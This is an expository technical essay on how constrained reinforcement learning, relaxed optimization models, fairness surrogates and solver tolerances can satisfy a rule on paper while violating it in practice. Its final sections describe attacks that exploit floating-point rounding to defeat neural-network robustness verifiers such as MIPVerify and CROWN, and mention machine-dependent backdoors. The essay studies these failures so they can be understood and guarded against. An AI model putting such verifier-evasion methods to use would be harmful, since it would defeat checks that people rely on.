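Reinforcement learning usually models a limit on expected cost as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the agent receives a reward and a cost, which represents something like contact with a hazard. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d. A developer can instead subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. This is the weighted sum again, and it no longer includes the limit d.

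Reinforcement learning has a case similar to the van that alternates between two wrong loads. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third, the base. From the base it must move to one of the two regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves at random, with equal probability, at every step. Suppose instead that the agent is rewarded by 1 per step in the base and by λ₁ and λ₂ per step in the two regions. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both equal 1,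 every policy scores the same, so the reward doesn't favor the correct one.

The Lagrangian method switches between these policies and meets the requirements on average over time, but stopping it at any moment yields a policy that violates them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that the multiplier has to keep being updated after training, and they give the policy the multiplier's current value as an input. Developers normally stop training and deploy the last policy, so they have to measure how far that policy exceeds its limit.

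The most direct comparison is in *CRAX*, where Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. One agent's costs were subtracted from its reward with a weight of 1, another agent used the plain Lagrangian method, and a third used the version with control terms. The table shows the number of tasks on which each agent's average cost ended below the limit.

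| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Plain Lagrangian | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Lagrangian with control terms | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The fixed-penalty agent also exceeded the limit by more. Its cost when it missed the limit ranged from 33.8 to 418, while neither Lagrangian agent's cost went above 26.5. The same penalty weight could be too strict on other tasks or levels. At the easiest level of a task that involved steering to goals around hazards, the fixed-penalty agent's cost was 10.2, and it earned about a fifth less reward than the Lagrangian agent did within the limit. At the next two levels, the fixed-penalty agent's cost was 50.2 and 87.5, both over the limit. A developer would get better results by tuning the weight for each task, but would have to do so 24 times.

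The Lagrangian agents gave up reward to comply with the cost limit. On the hardest version of a walking task in which a six-legged robot must keep most of its feet off the ground, both stayed far below the limit and earned no reward. Staying within the limit did not always require such caution. At the middle level of the goal task, the plain Lagrangian agent earned a reward of 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS, a method that restricts how far each update can change the policy, earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6.

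Final costs also don't show whether a method broke the limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained methods through training on a task where a humanoid robot must keep to a speed limit. All four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it at some point. Such violations matter a great deal if a real robot does the learning, though little in a simulator. The control terms reduced violations during training on every task where either Lagrangian agent had any.

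Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results on the older Safety-Gymnasium tasks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They used 2,000 of their 2,480 training runs to map how reward and cost respond to 25 fixed weights on eight tasks. The slope of the resulting curve is the shadow price, which varied widely between limits on the same task. They then compared the best fixed weight with two self-adjusting ones, at two limits per task. The average cost exceeded the limit in 7 of 16 cases for the fixed weight, in 4 for the plain Lagrangian method and in 7 for the version with control terms.

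The plain method's average cost never exceeded the limit by more than 11%. With control terms, one agent had a cost of 27.5 when the limit was 10. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of these terms, with the derivative term switched off, so their result is weak evidence against damping in general. Some runs also exceeded the limit when the average did not. In one case, the mean cost over ten runs was 16.8, below the limit of 25, but the standard deviation was 28. Spoor and colleagues call Lagrangian methods "not strict constraint enforcers by design".

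Other recent tests found larger violations. *SteinGate* (2026), which introduces a rival method, reports that Lagrangian agents stayed above the limit for long stretches. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes most algorithms' trouble staying safe to oscillation near the limit. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), Lagrangian agents that steered a simulated car to a target had a violation rate of 20.8% and a mean cost of 36.1.

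Part of the disagreement may come from the length of training, since a multiplier needs time to settle. The car agents trained for one or two million steps, those of Spoor and colleagues for 35 million, and those of Tomilin and colleagues for 500 million. The multiplier's settings also matter. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software package, warns that a high starting value or learning rate for the multiplier can ruin the reward, and low ones can lead to violations. Tomilin and colleagues varied the learning rate tenfold and found that the cost stayed within half a unit of the limit on two tasks but rose to 28.3 on a third.

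Reinforcement learning has a counterpart to the absolute-value penalty that uses no multipliers. The program keeps a running total of the cost, includes it in the agent's state, and penalizes every run that exceeds the limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that every optimal policy is feasible if the penalty is large enough, but training may not find an optimal policy. Tomilin and colleagues tested a similar design on the easiest goal task. With penalties of 1 and 5, the agent behaved as if there were no limit and ended with costs of about 93. With a penalty of 20, its cost fell to 12.2, but its reward also fell, from 34.6 at the smallest penalty to −11.2.

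## Relaxed formulations that admit impossible or unfair solutions

A relaxation removes a rule from the problem, so a planner can break that rule without the penalty that a soft constraint would impose. In the relaxed version of its problem, for example, the delivery firm's planner could cut up parcels.

A relaxation is harmless when breaking the original rule would not improve the objective. No legal solution can beat the best relaxed one, so if the best relaxed solution obeys the original rule, it is also the best legal solution.

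*Sufficient A Priori Conditions for the Linear Relaxation* (Prat, Lusby and Pinson, 2025) calls a relaxation exact if at least one of its best solutions obeys the original rule, and inexact if all of them break it. Because several solutions may tie for best, a solver may still return one that breaks the rule when the relaxation is exact, but another solution with the same score obeys it.

### A battery that charges and discharges at once

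The owner of a grid battery buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive, using an optimizer to set how much to charge and discharge in each hour. The model needs separate variables for charging and discharging because energy is lost in both directions. If the battery is 90% efficient each way, charging at 10 MW for an hour stores 9 MWh, and discharging that 9 MWh delivers 8.1 MWh to the grid.

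A real battery cannot charge and discharge at the same time, but this rule is awkward to include in an optimization model. One way is to require that charging power times discharging power equals zero. The feasible set is then not convex, since averaging a plan that only charges with one that only discharges gives a plan that does both. The other way is to give each hour a switch that is either 0 or 1. One battery then has about 17 million possible settings for a single day, and some models cover many batteries over a year. Planners therefore often drop the rule, which leaves a linear problem that solvers can handle quickly.

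Wholesale electricity prices sometimes fall below zero when wind and solar farms produce more than the grid can use, and sellers then pay buyers to take the power. Suppose the price is −$50 per MWh and the battery is full. The relaxed plan charges the battery at 10 MW while discharging it at 8.1 MW, which is impossible in practice but keeps the stored energy constant. On paper, the battery draws a net 1.9 MW from the grid and earns $95 an hour. At a price of +$50 per MWh, the same plan would lose $95 an hour.

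A real battery can also earn money by wasting energy, but more slowly. At this negative price, discharging 8.1 MWh in one hour costs $405, and recharging with 10 MWh in the next earns $500. The net gain is $95 over two hours, compared with $190 in the relaxed plan.

### When dropping the rule is safe

Prat and colleagues prove that the relaxation is exact if prices are never negative or if the battery has no losses. At positive prices, wasted energy costs money, so the optimizer avoids it. At a price of zero, wasting energy doesn't change earnings. On 26 May 2023, western Denmark had one hour with a price of zero and no hours with negative prices. Prat and colleagues found two plans for that day that each earned €131.76, only one of which charged and discharged the battery at the same time.

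Earlier work relied on similar conditions. In *Further Discussions on Sufficient Conditions for Exact Relaxation of Complementarity Constraints*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2015) required, among other conditions, that the price at the battery's location not be negative. They noted that this had usually been true but that renewable energy was making it less reliable. In *Sufficient Conditions for the Exact Relaxation of Complementarity Constraints for Storages*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reported that 9.62% of prices in the Texas real-time market were negative in February 2022, though only 0.004% were in July.

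Negative prices do not always lead to simultaneous charging and discharging either. An empty battery earns $500 an hour by charging at its full 10 MW, and discharging at the same time would only reduce this. Wasting energy becomes profitable when the battery would otherwise fill up before the negative prices end. Prat and colleagues prove that the relaxation is exact for a single run of negative prices if the battery can discharge enough beforehand to charge at full power throughout the run.

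They tested this on Danish prices for 25 March 2023, when four consecutive hours were negative. A 1 MWh battery that starts the day empty can charge through all four hours at up to 0.278 MW. With a charging limit of 0.27 MW, the relaxed plan was valid. With 0.28 MW, it charged and discharged at once in one hour, though only by a very small amount. The longest run of negative prices in 2023 lasted 32 hours, and most grid batteries fill up much faster than that.

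Cycling 1 MWh through a battery without changing its level costs c + ηd, where c and d are the costs per MWh of charging and discharging, and η is the share of energy that survives a round trip. In the example above, this is −50 + 0.81 × 50 = −$9.50, or −$95 for 10 MWh. Liu, Li and Guo (2026) show in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Exact Relaxation of Energy Storage* that, in their model, the relaxed problem has the same best value as the original if and only if it has a best schedule in which, in every period, cycling either saves no money or has no spare power available.

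A slightly tighter relaxation keeps the switch between charging and discharging but lets it take any value between 0 and 1, so the two share one power limit. If the limit is 10 MW in both directions, the full battery can charge at about 5.5 MW while discharging at 4.5 MW. A real battery can't do both at once, but in the model this still earns $52 an hour, compared with $95 without the switch.

A model can also waste energy to meet another constraint. Energy planners often require renewables to supply a certain share of annual demand. *Renewable Energy Targets and Unintended Storage Cycling* (Kittel and Schill, 2021) describes an hour in which wind and solar could supply more than the 100 MWh that consumers need. If the model charges a store with 10 MWh and gets 8 MWh back in the same hour, renewable generation rises to 102 MWh. The extra 2 MWh are lost in the store but count toward the target,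 and wasting them is cheaper than building another wind farm.

Kittel and Schill listed 18 European energy models and learned from personal communication that this behaviour had occurred in 12 of them. In their own test model, with a target of 80%, carbon dioxide emissions were 25% higher when the target ignored storage losses than when renewables had to cover all of them. Part of this increase occurs because a target that ignores losses also requires less renewable energy, regardless of cycling.

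Forbidding simultaneous charging and discharging would not fully solve this problem. The optimizer could charge storage in one surplus hour and discharge it in the next, so that renewables generate 110 and then 92 MWh, again 2 MWh more in total than consumers need. Kittel and Schill recommend changing the target so that renewables must cover all storage losses. This overshoots slightly, because an 80% target produces a share of 81.16% by the more usual definition, in which renewables cover only their proportionate share of the losses.

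### Restoring the rule, or rounding the plan

If only negative prices cause trouble, the planner needs the rule only in the hours that have them. Prat and colleagues prove that a model with switches only in those hours has the same best profit as the full model. For the Danish day with four hours of negative prices, this leaves 16 switch settings instead of 17 million.

Liu and colleagues solve the relaxed problem first and add switches only if the plan contains profitable cycling. In their five-period example, the relaxed plan's profit was $35.59. In the third period, it divided the battery's 6 MW of power between charging and discharging, with the switch at about 0.53. When they made the switch a yes-or-no choice in that period and solved again, the profit fell to $30.49, the same as in the full problem with a switch in every period.

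Rounding the relaxed plan can make it legal without making it the best legal plan. If the planner cancels the overlap in the third period and leaves the battery's energy level at the end of each period unchanged, the plan earns only about $29.25 at the example's prices. The relaxed plan left the battery empty in the third period because cycling paid better than storing energy. Once cycling is impossible, the best plan charges at full power in that period, but cancelling the overlap still leaves the battery empty.

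Rounding can cause a much larger loss. If the delivery planner leaves out the split parcel, the van carries only A, because nothing in the relaxed load indicates that B belongs in the van.

A small difference in value also doesn't show that a relaxed plan is usable. *Watts vs. Bytes* (2026) schedules a data centre's computing together with a 12 MW battery, and tests the effect of letting on-off choices take fractional values. Over 31 days, the relaxation changed the optimal value only slightly, but the battery was in charging and discharging mode at once in an average of seven periods a day. The overlap came from offers of backup services to the grid. In the base cases, the plan never scheduled charging and discharging together, so a planner who checked only the scheduled energy would have missed the overlap.

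### Equal scores and unequal decisions

Machine-learning developers often replace a rule with a smoother formula. For example, a classifier might give each loan applicant a score and accept everyone who scores above zero. One definition of fairness, demographic parity, requires it to accept the same share of men as of women. The difference between the two acceptance rates measures how far it is from parity.

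Training cannot easily use the acceptance rates, because acceptance is a step function of the score, flat on either side of zero. A popular substitute replaces the decision with the score and requires men and women to have the same average score. This constraint has a useful slope everywhere and is convex for linear classifiers.

A relaxed fairness constraint that compares only the groups' average scores can allow a very unfair classifier. Suppose a classifier approves loans for applicants who score above zero. Ten men all score 1, while two of ten women score 9 and the other eight score −1. Both groups average 1, but the classifier accepts every man and only a fifth of the women. Adding the same number to everyone's score can change who gets a loan without changing the difference between the averages.

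Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, measured how often this happens on real data. They trained linear classifiers and classifiers that allow curved boundaries on six datasets, with and without the constraint on average scores, and repeated each experiment ten times. In the CelebA dataset, for example, the task is to use 38 other attributes to predict whether a celebrity is smiling in a photograph, and the groups are men and women.

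The table gives the difference in positive predictions between the two groups, in percentage points, for four of the datasets. The last column shows results for SearchFair, the remedy Lohaus and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | Classifier | No constraint | Equal average scores | SearchFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | linear | 25 | 21 | 2 |
| CelebA | flexible | 20 | 17 | 1 |
| Adult (US incomes) | linear | 25 | 0 | 0 |
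| Adult (US incomes) | flexible | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| Dutch (incomes) | linear | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| Dutch (incomes) | flexible | 16 | 13 | 2 |
| Communities and Crime | linear | 65 | 15 | 1 |
| Communities and Crime | flexible | 67 | 45 | 2 |

On CelebA, the constraint reduced the linear classifier's difference in average scores from 0.51 to 0.02. The classifier was almost perfectly fair by the formula, but the real difference fell only from 25 points to 21. On the Adult data, the flexible classifier also nearly satisfied the formula, at 0.02, but was about as unfair as it was without the constraint.

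Flexible classifiers did worse than linear ones on three of these four datasets. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible classifier can satisfy the formula by greatly changing the scores of a few people, which moves the group's average while leaving most decisions unchanged and losing little accuracy. Training rewards accuracy, and in these datasets the fairer classifiers were usually less accurate.

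The formula did no harm where training for accuracy alone already treated the groups almost equally. Lohaus and colleagues also tested equality of opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people whose correct label is positive. On the Dutch data, classifiers trained without a constraint were already within 2 points of equality by this measure, and all the methods did about equally well.

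SearchFair still adds a smooth fairness formula to the training loss, with an adjustable weight, but it measures the trained classifier's fairness by counting its actual decisions. It's usually possible to find two weights whose classifiers favour opposite groups. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, the difference in actual decisions between the groups changes continuously with the weight, so some weight in between makes it zero. The program searches for that weight by repeatedly halving the interval, ten times in the experiments, and keeping the half in which the difference changes sign.

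The linear classifier that SearchFair found on CelebA had a real difference of only 2 points, although the average scores differed by 0.42. A strict limit on the difference in average scores would have excluded it. So the formula excludes some fair classifiers as well as admitting unfair ones. This means it isn't a relaxation in the strict sense, because the feasible set of a strict relaxation contains every solution that the original constraint allows.

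The guarantee covers fairness, up to sampling error, but not usefulness. On CelebA, the error rate rose modestly, with SearchFair's linear classifier wrong on 19% of the photographs, compared with 16% without a constraint. On the Adult data, the linear classifiers with a difference of zero gave everyone the same answer. On Communities and Crime, SearchFair's flexible classifier was wrong 32% of the time, hardly better than the 34% error rate of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

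The comparison also depends on how the researchers chose the other training settings. In the main experiments, they chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy. When they selected for fairness instead, the older methods caught up with SearchFair on most datasets, but still failed on CelebA with a linear classifier. On German Credit, the smallest dataset, SearchFair brought no significant improvement.

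### Formulas closer to the decision

Later researchers looked for formulas that behave more like the yes-or-no decision. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, call the difference between the formula and the real measure the surrogate-fairness gap. They trace much of it to people whose scores are far from the decision boundary, like the two women with a score of 9. They propose a bounded formula, which limits how much any one person can contribute.

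The best-known bounded formula is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. In the loan example, it gives a difference of 32 points between men and women. The real difference is 80 points, and the average scores showed none. Multiplying all scores by five before applying the sigmoid raises the measured difference to 79 points, because it makes the curve steeper and more like a step.

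A steeper curve is harder to train with. At a score of 1, its slope is about a sixth of what it was before the multiplication, so training gets a weaker signal from most of these applicants. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) reports the same trade-off for a formula based on the hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped curve. This formula follows the real measure more closely than the older formulas, but making it still steeper degrades the slopes that training relies on.

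A bounded formula can also admit an unfair classifier. If all the men score 0.1, the ordinary sigmoid gives each of them about 0.52. If half the women have very high scores and half very low ones, their average is 0.5. The two averages are almost equal, but the classifier accepts all of the men and only half of the women. This may help explain why, in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025), classifiers trained with a sigmoid did not come close to the intended fairness limit, while those trained with a smoothed step almost met it. Scaling the formulas brought the achieved level much closer to the intended one when the limits were tight.

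*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) avoids the substitute for linear classifiers and sets of rules by putting the limit on the classifier's actual decisions, using yes-or-no variables like the battery's switches. But *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) describes smooth substitutes as still the dominant approach, because they scale to larger problems.

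Fairness constraints remain difficult to impose on neural networks. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) builds limits on average predictions into the network, but finds that limits on yes-or-no decisions would make the computation impractical for many applications. For those limits, it suggests convex substitutes. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, write that there is no widely accepted method for training such networks under constraints.

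However, the step is a problem only for training. Once a classifier is finished, a developer can count how many people it accepts in each group with one pass through the test data, and can still reject it if it satisfies only the formula.

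## Numerical tolerance in solvers and neural-network verifiers

Even a solver that applies the original rule, with no penalty and no relaxation, applies it only to within a tolerance. As Hoen and colleagues write it out, SCIP accepts a solution x under the constraint a·x ≤ b if

(a·x − b) / max(1, |a·x|, |b|) < δ

Here a·x is a weighted sum of the variables, such as the total weight of the parcels in the van, and δ is 10⁻⁶ by default. So the tolerance is absolute for quantities below 1 and relative for larger ones, while Gurobi's 10⁻⁶ is absolute at any scale. HiGHS, an open-source solver, has a default of 10⁻⁷, according to its *List of options*. Gurobi's separate tolerance for variables that must be whole numbers is 10⁻⁵, ten times looser than its tolerance for constraints.

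Absolute and relative tolerances each work poorly for some quantities. If a constraint's limit is 10¹⁰, an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶ requires accuracy of one part in 10¹⁶, which is more than standard 64-bit floating-point numbers can hold, so Gurobi may reject the true optimum. A relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶ avoids this problem but allows a solution to exceed the limit by up to 10,000.

Some problems have no exact solution but do have one within the solver's tolerance. Gurobi's documentation gives the example x + 10⁸y = −1, where neither x nor y may be negative. Setting y to 0 makes x equal −1, which is outside the tolerance, but setting x to 0 makes y equal −10⁻⁸, which is within it. Two correct algorithms can therefore give different answers about whether the problem has a solution.

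### A sum that falls short by 2

*State-of-the-art Methods for Pseudo-Boolean Solving with SCIP* (Mexi, Kamp and colleagues, 2025) describes a case found while preparing SCIP for a competition that accepted only exact solutions. In the competition's pseudo-Boolean problems, every variable is 0 or 1 and every coefficient is a whole number. One test problem had 52 variables and a single equation, which required a weighted sum of the variables to equal 5,842,800. No choice of zeros and ones achieves this, but SCIP returned a choice whose sum was 5,842,798. The shortfall of 2 is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ of the target, which is within SCIP's relative tolerance, as a shortfall of 5 would also have been.

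Mexi and colleagues switched to an absolute tolerance, but this was not enough because the variables also have a tolerance. One coefficient in the equation is 5,567,264, so raising its variable by 0.00000036 adds the missing 2. The variable still counts as a whole number, and the equation holds. The shortfall returns when SCIP rounds the variables at the end.

A small enough tolerance would prevent this. If every variable is within ε of a whole number, rounding changes the sum by at most εC, where C is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The accepted sum is within ε of the target, and the rounded sum is a whole number, so the rounded sum can miss the target only if rounding changes the sum by at least 1 − ε. Any tolerance below 1/(C + 1) is therefore safe. For this problem, that limit is 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. With larger coefficients it can be as low as 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and at that level SCIP would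 start to reject valid solutions. Mexi and colleagues instead kept the tolerance and made SCIP round each candidate before checking it. With both changes, a parallel version of SCIP proved on 20 processor cores that the problem has no solution.

In this problem, the solver only has to find a solution and has no score to improve. But when no valid solution exists, any solution that passes the check is invalid, and searching longer makes the solver more likely to find one.

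### Receivers without a signal

An absolute tolerance can be larger than the quantities it applies to. In *Towards an accurate solution of wireless network design problems*, D'Andreagiovanni and Gleixner (2016) planned WiMAX networks to serve as many receivers as possible. A receiver counts as served if its signal is at least δ times the sum of noise and interference, where δ is between about 6 and 13 depending on the network. Solvers need this condition in linear form, so planners rewrite it as signal − δ × interference ≥ δ × noise. Very little of the transmitted power reaches a receiver, and noise and interference together are typically around 10⁻⁹ or less, so a solver can accept a violation larger than the terms in the inequality.

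For a network with 900 receivers, the commercial solver CPLEX returned a plan that supposedly served 890. D'Andreagiovanni and Gleixner recalculated the signal ratios and found that the plan served 14. Across ten test networks, the plans were supposed to serve 3,022 receivers in total but served 321.

Multiplying the inequalities by 10¹² doesn't change their mathematical meaning, but it makes the tolerance much stricter relative to them. CPLEX then reported 202 receivers as served in the largest network, of which 200 had service. In all ten networks, the plans from the rescaled models served more receivers than the original plans. So the tolerance had inflated the score and also led the search away from plans that would have worked. Rescaling did not remove every error, as 56 of the 1,179 receivers reported as served still lacked service. An exact calculation found slightly different power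 levels that served every receiver listed in the rescaled plans, but no power levels could do this for the original plans.

### A closed facility that still ships goods

Planners often need a rule that goods can leave a facility only if the firm has paid to open it. Modellers usually write this as y ≤ 1,000,000·z, where y is the flow of goods and z is 1 if the facility is open and 0 if it is closed. They call this a big-M constraint, after the large number M (here a million), which they choose to exceed any realistic flow. The constraint forces the flow to zero when the facility is closed and has no effect when it is open.

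But a z of 0.00001 also counts as 0 at Gurobi's default setting, and it lets 10 units through. Suppose opening the facility costs €50,000 and a customer needs 8 units. Setting z to 0.000008 allows the delivery and costs €0.40 in the model. After z is rounded to 0, the plan has a closed facility that ships 8 units.

The solver reaches this result by its normal method, branch and bound. It first solves a relaxation in which z may take any value between 0 and 1. Opening costs money, so the best relaxed solution makes z as small as the flow allows, which is y divided by a million. Normally the solver would then split the problem in two, with the facility open in one part and closed in the other. But if z is within the tolerance of 0, the solver treats it as a whole number and doesn't split. Here a tolerance of a hundred-thousandth removes almost €50,000 of the opening cost, which the firm would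 otherwise pay in full.

Gurobi's documentation of *IntegralityFocus*, a setting meant to counter the problem, calls such a leak a trickle flow. The setting is off by default. In *Unexpected rouding errors*, a post to Gurobi's user forum, Holzhauser (2015) reported the effect with an M of about 4,520. Gurobi returned flows of 0.017, 0.020 and 0.023 with the switch at 0, but turned the switch on for flows between 0.026 and 0.033. The default tolerance would have allowed leaks of up to 0.045, so the solver didn't use all the slack. This fits Gurobi's statement that its solver does not explicitly search for slightly infeasible solutions.

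The best remedy is a smaller M. If the flow can never exceed 1,000 units, an M of 1,000 limits the leak to 0.01. A tighter tolerance also reduces the leak but can't eliminate it. Some modellers hide the large coefficient by replacing it with a chain of six constraints that each multiply by 10. Gurobi's documentation shows that this doesn't help, because the chain still multiplies a tiny error by a million. Modellers can also state the rule directly, as "if z = 0 then y = 0". Gurobi supports this form, which may be more accurate but is often slower, according to its documentation.

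### How many of a solver's decisions are wrong

The cases so far all went wrong, so they don't show how common such errors are. Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, measured this by rechecking SCIP's decisions in exact arithmetic, which uses fractions and never rounds. They tested 57 problems that SCIP solves easily and 50 that researchers had collected for their numerical difficulty. They ran each problem twice, the second time with the variables and constraints reordered.

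Branch and bound keeps splitting a problem until it can stop at each part, called a leaf, for one of three reasons. The leaf has no solution, it can't beat the best solution so far, or its relaxed solution already has whole numbers where it needs them. Hoen and Gleixner distinguish four errors:

- In a solution error, SCIP accepts whole-number values that no choice of the other variables can make exactly valid.
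- In a bound error, it discards a leaf that could still have beaten the best solution so far.
- In a gap error, the accepted solution has an exact version, but with a worse score than the leaf's relaxation, so the leaf may contain something better.
- In an infeasibility error, it discards a leaf as unsolvable although the relaxation there has an exact solution.

Nearly all the decisions were correct. With the problems in their original order, SCIP made 40 errors in about 20 million leaves on the easy set, or one in 500,000. On the hard set it made 456 errors in 8.4 million leaves, or one in about 18,000. It made no errors on 55 of the easy problems and 25 of the hard ones, though some of these runs stopped at the three-hour limit before finishing. Hoen and Gleixner conclude that solvers of this kind are generally robust on well-behaved problems. This is strong evidence that solvers do not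 routinely get around their constraints.

However, the rate of wrong decisions is less informative about the final answer, because that answer comes from a single leaf. The table shows six problems in their original order, and lower values are better in all of them.

| Problem | Leaves | Wrong decisions | SCIP's best value | Exact best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPM2 (easy set) | 688,018 | 39 | 13.75 | 13.75 |
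| BERND2 | 31,081 | 4 | 11,209 | 113,091 |
| ALU10_1 | 883 | 2 | 86 | no solution |
| ALU10_7 | 811 | 1 | 83 | at least 1,243,230 |
| NS1866531 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| AIM-200 | 7,414 | 1 | no solution | 200 |

Thirty-nine wrong decisions did no harm on VPM2, while a single one on ALU10_7 produced a value that is wrong by a factor of more than 14,900. On twelve of the hard problems, SCIP's value in at least one run was clearly better than exact arithmetic allows, and only AIM-200 had a large error in the other direction. Branch and bound explains most of this imbalance, because the solver keeps the best solution it has accepted and discards every leaf that can't beat it. If a false solution has a very good score, the solver discards the leaves that contain real ones.

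Hoen and Gleixner then tightened the tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. On six hard problems, including BERND2 and ALU10_1, SCIP either avoided the error or ran out of time, but on others it still accepted slightly invalid solutions. SCIP also had to search many more leaves, which creates more chances for error. The study used a simplified SCIP without most of its usual preprocessing, so the rates may differ in everyday use.

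### False counterexamples in a computer proof

In *Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing*, Fravel and Hildebrand (2026) found that tolerances interfered with a mathematical proof. A formulation is ideal if every corner of its relaxed feasible set has whole-number values where the original problem requires them. The relaxation is then exact for any linear objective, so the solver never needs to split the problem. The hand proof that a standard formulation for packing two rectangles without overlap is ideal takes seven pages, and no hand proof is known for two newer formulations.

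Fravel and Hildebrand used Gurobi to search for a counterexample. Their program treats the sizes of the rectangles as variables and maximizes how far the binary variables at a corner are from 0 or 1. If the maximum is zero, no counterexample exists.

The difficulty is in defining a corner, which in two dimensions is a point where two distinct boundary lines cross. For example, the lines y = 0 and y = εx cross only at x = 0. But if ε and the tolerance are both 10⁻⁶, every point on the first line from x = −1 to x = 1 also passes as a point on the second, so the solver can report any of them as a corner. Some constraints in the packing problem similarly coincide when a certain gap shrinks to zero. The proof should cover every positive gap, but a solver can only handle gaps of at least some ε. Fravel and Hildebrand report that the smaller they made ε, the more easily Gurobi exploited its tolerances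 to produce false corners with fractional values.

Fravel and Hildebrand therefore set ε to a tenth of the container's width. They also tightened Gurobi's tolerances to 10⁻⁹ and turned off a search routine that looks for slightly better solutions nearby. For the standard formulation, the maximum was then zero in all six cases they had to check. The proofs don't cover gaps smaller than a tenth of the width, and they acknowledge this hole. Tolerance does less damage here than in the facility example, because a loose check admits extra counterexamples, which makes a true statement harder to prove but doesn't help prove a false one. Other numerical errors, such as wrongly discarded leaves, could still make a false statement easier to prove.

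### What a neural-network verifier proves

An image classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. Changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can change the result. A verifier tries to prove that no such change exists for a given image. It considers every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some bound, such as 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and looks for the original class's smallest lead over the next-highest class. If that lead is positive, the classification is robust within the bound. The verifier MIPVerify writes this search as a mixed-integer problem and passes it to the solver Gurobi.

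The proof is about the network as a mathematical function, but users run a program that rounds after every operation. Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A network's scores are sums of many products, and different software libraries and chips add them in different orders. The intended constraint is that the running program's answer never changes within the bound, but the verifier checks this for a slightly different function.

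### Searching for the rounding error

In ordinary use, SCIP and Gurobi exploit the tolerance only when their search happens to reach a slightly invalid solution that scores well. An attacker deliberately chooses a problem on which the error occurs and matters. An error rate of one in 18,000 may reassure a planner, but an attacker needs only one error and can search for it.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, carried out an early systematic attack of this kind on MIPVerify, using networks they had trained to recognize handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They first darkened an image until MIPVerify only just certified it as robust, and darkening it by another ten-millionth would have lost the certificate. They then looked for the permitted variation of this image on which the correct class had the smallest lead. MIPVerify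 returns this variation as a counterexample if the attacker requires a slightly larger lead than the network has. Finally, they made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of pixels and kept those that reduced the lead computed by the real software. At this scale the lead fluctuates mostly because of rounding, so the search accumulates rounding errors that favour the wrong class.

They tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the network's arithmetic, and 82 of the 320 attempts succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded against every implementation on each dataset. The most successes were against Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, where attempts succeeded on 7 of the digits and 25 of the photographs. In 18 cases, the software already misclassified the image from the second step. Most failed attempts had not come close enough to a lead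 of zero, in some cases because MIPVerify ran out of time.

Jia and Rinard had to construct images on the edge of robustness, so the attack doesn't show that certificates for ordinary images are usually wrong. The largest lead their last step overcame was 0.00032, so one might verify a bound of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999, or require a minimum lead. Jia and Rinard reply that such adjustments guarantee nothing, particularly if the attacker also supplies the network.

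Jia and Rinard demonstrated this on CROWN, a verifier that computes conservative bounds on the scores instead of the exact smallest lead. These bounds were conservative enough to defeat the first attack, and CROWN certified none of the darkened digits. They then built a small network in which one class has a fixed score of 10⁻⁷ and the other should always score zero, because in exact arithmetic the input to the neuron that produces the second score can reach zero but never exceed it. CROWN certified the network, yet rounding raised the second score above the first on all five implementations. Multiplying the scores by ten million and clipping them to between −2 and 2 would give them ordinary sizes, so requiring a minimum lead would not catch the fault.

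### Backdoors that depend on the machine

By 2025, several verifiers accounted for rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that such a verifier correctly bounds what the network would output in exact arithmetic, but may not bound what it outputs on a particular machine. Running the verifier itself in exact arithmetic would not solve this problem.

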